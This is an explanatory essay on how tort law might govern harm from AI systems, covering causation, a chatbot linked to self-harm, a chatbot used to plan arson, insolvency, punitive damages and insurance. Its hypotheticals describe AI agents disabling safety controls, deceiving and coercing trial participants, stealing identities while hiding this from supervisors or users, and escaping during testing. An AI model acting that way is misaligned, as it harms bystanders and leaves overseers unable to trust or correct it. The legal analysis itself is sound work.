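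Courts could make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan notes that judges have often relaxed the requirement when the usual rules would shut out a whole category of plaintiffs with good claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court reasoned in 1998 that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction rule, under which a model's clearly unacceptable behavior would be enough to get a negligence claim to a jury. Disabling a safety control to meet a production target seems like a good example of such behavior.

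*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare plaintiffs from proposing a better design. This fits the existing categories poorly because bad training data affects every copy of the model, not just one unit.

### Dividing responsibility among several companies

Boeing agreed not to blame anyone else for the Ethiopian crash, but the companies behind the plant's AI agent would probably blame each other. Geistfeld's project would set each company's duties according to what that company could control. The developer chose the data for the original model, so it is responsible for the model's basic behavior. The engineering firm decided which equipment the agent could operate, and the plant's owner could watch what the agent did.

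This works well when one party is clearly at fault. If the engineering firm forgot the lock, Ramakrishnan would probably not hold the developer liable unless it had reason to expect such carelessness. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) puts more responsibility on developers, relying on a US Supreme Court case about turbines that became dangerous after others added parts containing asbestos. The court held that the turbine makers could have a duty to warn about those parts. But that was a maritime case, and in 2012 California's supreme court had taken a narrower view of manufacturers' liability in a similar case, partly because it doubted that they could insure against such risks.

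The institute's work may eventually make these answers more consistent. Its council approved the project in October 2024, according to the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ramakrishnan is helping Geistfeld draft the principles, and they have about 60 advisers, including the top lawyers at leading AI companies. The institute scheduled a June 26, 2026, meeting on a draft, according to its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its council and members would still have to approve the text, and Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade. Courts can cite drafts before then, but they don't have to follow even the final version.

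### A chatbot slightly raises the risk of self-harm

Suppose 20 million people in a large state use a chatbot, and 10,000 of them would harm themselves in a given year without it. Suppose also that the chatbot agrees too readily with users who feel hopeless, which raises the number by 5 percent, to 10,500.

Maya is one of the 10,500, and she sues. The developer owed her ordinary care, she may be able to prove that it knew the chatbot was too agreeable, and her injury is real. But on these figures, the chance that the chatbot caused her injury is 500 in 10,500, or about 5 percent. She has to show that the chance is more than 50 percent, which would normally require the chatbot to have more than doubled her risk. If all 10,500 people sued with only these statistics, they would all lose, although the chatbot hurt 500 of them.

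The same figures can work for the state because it doesn't need to know which 500 people the chatbot hurt. If each case costs the public $40,000 in emergency care and treatment, the state has lost $20 million. Counties took the same approach in the opioid lawsuits.

Some individuals could still win. Suppose 20,000 of the users are severely depressed teenagers. Without the chatbot, 200 of them would harm themselves, and with it, 600 would. For each of those 600, the chance that the chatbot caused the harm is 400 in 600, or 67 percent. Everyone else's case gets weaker, because the chatbot caused the harm for only 100 of the other 9,900 people who hurt themselves. Lawyers therefore have good reason to look for groups at especially high risk. Chat logs can also help. If Maya has a transcript in which the chatbot encourages her to hurt herself, she has evidence about her own case that few opioid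 patients had about theirs.

Courts could also change what counts as a loss. Geistfeld and Herbosch both compare AI causation with medical malpractice. Some courts let patients recover for a lost chance of survival, so a doctor who reduced that chance by 30 percentage points might pay 30 percent of the damages. Under this rule, if self-harm cost each person $1 million, Maya would get about $47,600. All 10,500 people together would get $500 million, the same total as paying the 500 real victims in full. But courts have mostly limited the rule to medical cases. Geistfeld worries that a duty means nothing if nobody can ever prove causation, though he doesn't want to give plaintiffs a "free pass." As of May 2026, his project had not yet worked on causation in depth.

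### Problems with the population claim

A 5 percent rise is hard to detect. In a yearly count of 10,000, it would add 500 cases, which would stand out if nothing else changed, because chance typically moves such a count by only about 100. But a recession or a new drug could easily have a bigger effect than the chatbot. A county with 1 percent of the users would expect 100 cases, and the five added by the chatbot would be too few to distinguish from normal variation. In Cabell County, by contrast, the rate of fatal overdoses rose nearly thirteenfold. No federal database records what a chatbot said in each county. The best evidence against the developer would probably be its own experiments comparing versions of the chatbot, if it had run any.

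The chatbot may also prevent self-harm. If it hurt 500 users but kept 600 others from harming themselves, total self-harm would fall, and the state would have no increase to sue over, even though 500 users were injured.

Even with a clear increase, the state would need a suitable legal claim. A public nuisance claim might fail in Maryland for the same reasons the opioid claims did. A consumer protection claim would avoid the argument about public rights, but the state would have to find something misleading in what the developer told customers.

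If someone uses several chatbots, the companies can blame each other. *Holding AI Accountable* (Anat Lior, 2024) suggests market-share liability, under which each company pays according to its share of sales. California's supreme court adopted it in 1980 for DES, a drug that many companies had sold in identical form and whose harm appeared years later. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it for anything else. It also fits most chatbot cases poorly, because chatbots differ and a person's account usually shows which one they used.

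Free speech protection is another difficulty, mainly in the chatbot case, because an overly agreeable answer looks much more like protected speech than the plant case's command to disable a shutoff. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* predicts that the First Amendment will matter more to AI companies than Section 230. It also predicts more failure-to-warn claims, which need not attack expression directly. But a warning about agreeable chatbots might not have helped Maya much if she was already relying on one.

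Geistfeld also has trouble deciding when a chatbot is a product. He thinks the essential feature of a product is that its maker has built the safety decisions into it, so a court can judge the product separately from the maker's conduct. Distinguishing an app's content from its design doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a product, because everything a language model produces is information. His advisers were lukewarm about his first attempt at a better distinction.

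Legislators could avoid much of this by setting up a compensation fund. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* discusses the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay Maya something without a trial over causation, but it would also pay many people whom the chatbot hadn't hurt.

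### A user commits a crime with a model's help

In the third case, a man spends three weeks asking a chatbot how to get into a former business partner's warehouse and set a fire that nobody will notice in time. The developer's software flags the conversations. An employee reads them and closes the man's account, but nobody calls the police. A week later, the man burns down the warehouse and kills the night guard.

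The guard's family can easily prove their loss, and a jury might well find the developer careless. Whether the developer owed a duty of care is much less certain. Courts often don't require sellers to investigate their customers. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers don't have to check whether buyers have valid licenses. The family would reply that the developer did more than sell a useful product to a stranger, because its chatbot helped plan this fire and its employee had read the plan.

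They could make two arguments about causation. One is that the man couldn't have set the fire without the chatbot's help, which fails if he could have found the same advice online. The other is that the police would have stopped him if the developer had called them, which depends on how detailed the threats were and whether the police could have found him in a week. His crime probably doesn't break the causal chain, since it is what the employee had reason to fear.

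### Suspicious users and suspicious orders

The family would like to compare the developer to an opioid distributor, which has to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

AI developers resemble opioid distributors in some ways. A distributor sees a pharmacy's orders over time, and a developer can see a user's questions, so both may notice danger before anyone else. Both can also stop serving the customer. Under a federal court decision about Masters Pharmaceutical, a distributor can't escape its duty to report an order by reducing or deleting it, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA’s manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*. A similar rule for chatbots would have required the employee to do more than close the account.

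This has already come up. OpenAI suspended the account of a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It reportedly had not told the police about her, according to Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*.

But the distributors' duty came from a statute, the Controlled Substances Act, according to the DEA's guidance. The guard's family would be asking a judge to create a duty. The act also gave the DEA power over distributors. In 2023 the agency decided that Morris & Dickson had not shown that it should keep its registrations to handle controlled drugs, in a case about thousands of unusually large orders the company had not reported (Federal Register (2023)). No comparable US agency licenses AI developers.

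The customers are different too. A distributor reports a licensed business for ordering too many pills, which it can count, while an AI developer would report a private person for what they wrote, which is harder to judge. According to Lawfare, if courts extend *Tarasoff*, the ruling on therapists, to chatbots, one of the main questions would be how to balance protecting people with respecting users' privacy.

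Lior (2026) supports limiting the duty to cases that an AI system has flagged and a person has reviewed, which would cover the warehouse fire. But a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers, so legislators would probably have to require the reviews as well. A judge deciding one family's case would struggle to design rules like these.

### Safety records without a certifying regulator

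No regulator certifies AI models, which also affects the plant and chatbot cases. The developer can't tell a jury that an agency approved its model, as Boeing could with the 737 MAX. But plaintiffs lose a source of evidence, because the certification process made Boeing produce records that lawyers later used against it. California and New York now require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures, but neither state certifies models as safe.

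Sharkey thinks lawsuits can partly fill the gap for now. Drug companies keep learning about side effects after the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, partly because patients may sue, and regulators can use what the companies learn. Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits may instead discourage testing, because a company that tests for dangers creates evidence that it knew about them. Both effects are plausible, but the second is probably stronger for AI because no regulator requires the tests. A cautious lawyer might dislike written records after the Boeing cases, in which the plaintiffs' best evidence included Boeing's own report of a pilot's slow response in a simulator.

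*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers document their systems the way aviation companies document software. Under the DO-178C standard, aviation companies keep records at every stage so that outsiders can trace the software's development and audit it. An AI developer could likewise record its training data, test results, unexpected behavior and release decisions. In the plant case, such records might show that the agent had disabled safety controls in tests and that a manager had released it anyway.

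The comparison with AI has limits, because a model can develop abilities that nobody planned. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to particular code and a test of that code. For a trained model, the engineer can record the requirement and the test, but no code between them explains the result. Documentation also doesn't guarantee safety. Boeing worked under strict documentation rules and still misjudged how pilots would respond to MCAS. The records were more useful for establishing fault after the crashes than for preventing them.

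Kierans and colleagues argue that good records would also protect careful companies from liability. That may be true for a company that fixed the dangers it found, but a company that found a danger and did nothing would be better off in court without the records. Legally requiring companies to keep records would therefore work better than encouraging them to.

Even without such a law, voluntary standards can influence a negligence case. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling that it was careless to sail a tugboat without a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't excuse poor testing by showing that its competitors tested just as badly. But Kierans and colleagues go too far in suggesting that many developers are already in breach because they seem to lack the plans for halting dangerous projects that a voluntary federal framework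 recommends. A judge or jury could consider that framework, but would still have to decide what was reasonable.

### Will AI suits follow the opioid pattern?

Hayden Miller, a litigator at the law firm Brown Rudnick, thinks parts of the opioid cases might carry over to AI. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), Miller points out that in 2012 opioids were an accepted part of medicine and investors loved social media. In 2013 the DEA approved a record production quota for oxycodone, and the US government is similarly enthusiastic about AI today. Miller also expects cities to consider suing AI companies over shootings, because federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products.

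This history is a fair warning that government support can disappear quickly, but it is weaker evidence of who would win in court. A city would have to show that chatbots had increased the number of shootings, and a handful of terrible cases can't establish that.

Gerard Stegmaier and Eric Alexander, who have both worked as corporate defense lawyers, think the opioid suits stretched the law too far. In an article for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), they call the theory of causation "circuitous" because it traced harm from prescription pills to street drugs and then to the cost of local services. They object that nothing linked specific shipments to those harms. This objection is too sweeping, given the detailed evidence about pharmacies in Cabell County, but it would be strong against many claims about chatbots.

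They still expect such suits against AI companies. Large lawsuits take years to prepare. They estimate that work on the social media cases began about two years before the federal courts grouped 84 of them in 2022. They also expect judges to be reluctant to dismiss cases brought by grieving parents, even when the companies have good legal defenses.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* questions whether mass torts are a sensible way to govern AI. Its example is Roundup, a weedkiller that the US Environmental Protection Agency considers unlikely to cause cancer. A San Francisco jury nevertheless awarded one man $289 million, which courts later cut to $21 million, and the manufacturer has paid more than $10 billion over about 154,000 other suits. A jury considering a chatbot's effect on self-harm would have even less official science to rely on.

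Elizabeth Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts in different places to take inconsistent approaches because no single federal standard exists. Abraham and Sharkey want some of that variety because they think no single rule suits every kind of AI harm. They argue that some cases should fall under negligence and others under product liability, strict liability or new laws. That seems right for cases as different as the plant, the chatbot and the fire, but applying different rules makes the cases harder to combine. A ruling about the plant's shutoff would do little for Maya. Opioid-style litigation is therefore most likely to come from a large group of suits over one kind of harm from similar products, such as self-harm among teenagers who use chatbots.

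## Could lawsuits restrain an AI company whose product might cause a catastrophe?

Most suits against AI developers are over harm that a large company could afford to pay for. AI companies and outside researchers also worry about disasters that nobody could pay for, such as terrorists releasing a deadly virus with a model's help. Damages would do little for the victims, but lawsuits could still be useful if fear of them led companies to prevent such a disaster.

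### How liability is supposed to work

Suppose a developer is considering a $30 million safety test that would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The test would prevent $50 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing. If the accident would hurt only outsiders who couldn't sue, the developer would save $30 million by skipping the test. If it expected to pay for the accident, it would run the test and come out $20 million ahead on average.

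The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this incentive should be the main way to govern advanced AI. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he points out that it works even while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle that question before writing rules, whereas a court acts only after somebody gets hurt. He also argues that bystanders need liability more than customers do, because an unhappy customer can switch to a competitor.

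The theory depends on victims being able to find out who harmed them, prove it and collect. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt each of these. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair, and election interference doesn't fit the usual categories of injury. Weil concedes some gaps too. If one company's release pushes a rival to rush, and the rival's model then causes an accident, the victims can't realistically sue the first company.

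### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion plans to release a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would spend $900 million to remove the risk but not $2 billion, although society would be better off even if removing the risk cost $9 billion.

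After the disaster, victims could collect at most 10 cents on the dollar. They would probably get much less, because a company's market value depends on future profits that the disaster might wipe out. Purdue, which could not pay its opioid claimants in full, had the same problem on a smaller scale.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause a $200 billion disaster, and can choose among three safety programs. The table shows what each choice would cost if the developer had to pay for the harm however careful it had been.

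| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

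The comprehensive program is best for society. It costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents another $1.8 billion of expected harm. But the developer does best with the basic program.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law works better here, because a developer that takes reasonable care can escape liability. His figures only partly support this. If courts required the advanced program, the developer would choose it, since $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if they required the comprehensive program, it would go back to the basic one, because escaping liability isn't worth $200 million to it. So negligence law helps only when the required precautions are cheap compared with what the company could lose.

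A company already close to ruin has even less to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that it might race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

These calculations leave out a lot, including executives' wish to keep their jobs and reputations. Insolvency may also not be the main problem. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading AI companies. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while many start-ups could not, though the largest start-ups have grown enormously since then. To his surprise, he concluded that other problems mattered more: the race for market share, overconfident founders (higher damages won't deter someone who is sure that nothing will go wrong), and safety research that one company pays for but its rivals also benefit from.

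### Weil's plan to punish near misses

Weil agrees that a court can't collect after a true catastrophe, so he wants to charge developers earlier. His plan starts with strict liability, which already applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities. His example in *Your AI Breaks It?* is a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbor has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions. Courts have been reluctant to extend strict liability to other activities, so developers might not face it unless legislators impose it.

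Strict liability alone doesn't solve the insolvency problem, as the table shows. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a small accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial that can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Punitive damages would equal that expected loss, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

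That is 200 times the compensatory damages, and courts often reduce awards with much smaller ratios. Existing law also generally requires malice or recklessness, which Weil admits plaintiffs could rarely prove. He argues that state courts or legislatures could change both rules, because punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation doesn't deter enough.

The 0.2 percent estimate is harder to defend, because nobody knows how to measure such a risk, and changing the estimate to 0.02 percent would cut the award by 90 percent. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate risks, and must do so before any accident has given them evidence. That is reasonable, but a regulator can order a test without first estimating the danger precisely.

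The $2 billion figure is also right only if every similar deployment ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, juries would have to award $20 billion each time to create the same incentive. Many developers couldn't pay that much, so the insolvency problem would return.

Weil accepts that his plan works badly if a disaster comes without any smaller accident first. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also conceded that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large risk. For example, a developer might train its model not to deceive trial participants, but the model might still deceive people when the stakes were higher. Weil would have juries base punitive damages on how closely the risk of small accidents is connected to the large risk, which would make the jury's task harder still.

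### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Weil mainly objects that courts ask overly narrow questions in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. That would be a serious gap, because no established practice makes a very capable model reliably safe.

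Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong about the law. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, so the decision to release a product can itself be negligent. A developer that told a jury it had released its model despite having no way to make it safer would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defense.

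He is probably right about a model that does obvious harm and little good. It would be harder to persuade a jury that a company should never have released a model that hundreds of millions of people find useful. The Pennsylvania case was about a drug whose dangers allegedly outweighed its benefits for every patient, and few general-purpose models will be like that.

Weil's own objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for the harm they cause without rewarding them for all the good they do. Suppose a model can find security flaws in software. Defenders use it to prevent $5 billion of damage, and criminals use it to cause $1 billion. Releasing the model is good for the public, but a developer that earns $500 million from it and has to pay for the criminals' attacks would not release it. Weil would address this with subsidies, such as grants and prizes for useful kinds of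 AI. That works in principle, but governments would have to identify the benefits and pay for them, whereas under negligence a court can weigh the benefits itself.

The two proposals are closer in practice when a model misbehaves on its own. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities and hides this from the user. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that covers such cases. The developer would have to pay if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

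Ramakrishnan would use his malfunction rule instead, so the victims could reach a jury just by showing what the agent did. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that clearly violates the public's expectations of safety. The rule would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert, since many people who understand these models used to work for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access.

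The main difference is that a careful developer could still win in court under Ramakrishnan's rule. His rule also does less about misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist exactly as asked may not have malfunctioned in any obvious sense.

Negligence also seldom covers purely financial loss, a gap that could matter a great deal in a catastrophe. An AI system that took down a payment network could cost businesses billions without damaging their property. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts should extend developers' duty of care to such losses when the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Negligence does cover some dangers that product liability misses, because a developer can be careless with a model it never sells. For example, the model might escape during testing, or a foreign government might steal it.

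### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage safety testing, since a bad test result can help a plaintiff prove causation or win punitive damages. This concern applies to both plans. He finds it especially troubling in AI because the developers employ most of the leading experts, so the public depends on them to discover the risks.

Strict liability removes one reason for secrecy, since a plaintiff no longer has to prove carelessness, but it leaves other reasons in place and may add a new one. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs that can connect the model to a cyberattack. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing could therefore be cheaper for the developer under strict liability, even though it is riskier. In a negligence case, a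 jury could hold that choice against the developer.

Legislators could respond by adding extra damages when a company failed to investigate a danger or hire independent auditors. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe, so that directors would risk their own money even if the company could not be saved. Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas deserve attention but would not be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and give independent inspectors the power to check. In 2024 he wrote that such rules might be premature, but he says he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

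Weil responds to proposals like this by arguing that regulators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that no list of rules would make a very powerful model safe. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against requirements to test, report and allow inspections, which would give regulators, courts and the juries Weil relies on information they lack.

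### Insurance and its limits

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to cover the risk itself. Developers would then have to pay for the risk before release instead of facing only a distant threat of lawsuits, and insurers would have their own money at stake. But some states, including California, don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change that rule for the two parts of his plan to work together.

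Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI losses. Many existing business policies cover these losses only because nobody thought to exclude them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80 percent of these forms. Special AI policies cover at most about $50 million. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in a larger market.

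Insurers have good reasons to be nervous. They usually base prices on years of past claims, but AI changes too fast for those claims to be a reliable guide. Three developers also supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

Insurance would cover little, if any, of the damage from a catastrophe. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage on the commercial market, which is 0.2 percent of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. Ordinary policies also exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't cover many of the disasters people fear most.

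Nuclear power offers one way around this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, and the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves the rest to the government. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict documentation rules. Weil objects that engineers know how to make reactors safe but not how to make very powerful AI safe, so developers should bear the whole risk. Going by the figures in the table, though, a developer's liability is already capped at what it owns, and Price-Anderson at least makes other companies pay beyond that point.

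Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could insure one another through a jointly owned company, as nuclear operators do, giving each a financial reason to check its rivals' safety. Nuclear insurers have adjusted premiums by up to about 40 percent based on their engineers' inspections. It is unclear how well this would work for AI. Many scholars doubt insurers have done much to improve cybersecurity, and insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay. A handful of developers also couldn't pay $10 trillion between them, so the inspections would probably be worth more than the coverage.

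### How legislators can close or open the route

Congress has shielded a manufacturing industry from lawsuits before. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most suits against the makers of small aircraft once the plane, or the part that failed, is more than 18 years old. Cessna later resumed production. The act covers planes with fewer than 20 seats that aren't used for scheduled passenger service, so it did not protect Boeing in the 737 MAX cases.

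The act has exceptions that would be useful in any similar law for AI. People on the ground can still sue, and so can the victims of a manufacturer that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the defect. The second exception works because aircraft makers have to give a regulator safety information. An AI law that copied the protection without creating such a regulator would remove the threat of lawsuits and put nothing in its place. The act's 18-year limit would also make no sense for models that developers replace within months.

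The European Union is making it easier to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Europeans will therefore not have to argue, as the families suing OpenAI do, about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the case, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and the company then has to rebut that.

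The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a government recover the public costs of a disaster. It also can't make a bankrupt company pay. The EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

US states have legislated first. California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California's and New York's safety laws for the largest developers also cover models that, without meaningful human oversight, do things that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Ramakrishnan lists further bills in Michigan and Florida that would let families sue over chatbots that harm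 minors.

Some proposals in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and others would limit state AI laws. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal claim modeled on product liability. The same year, the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked many state AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A more recent proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would combine limits on state laws with a federal duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty.

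A federal statute that overrode state tort law could end claims that state courts had spent years developing. Its effect would depend on its wording. A ban on state rules written specifically for AI might leave ordinary negligence suits untouched, but a ban on state liability for AI developers would end them.
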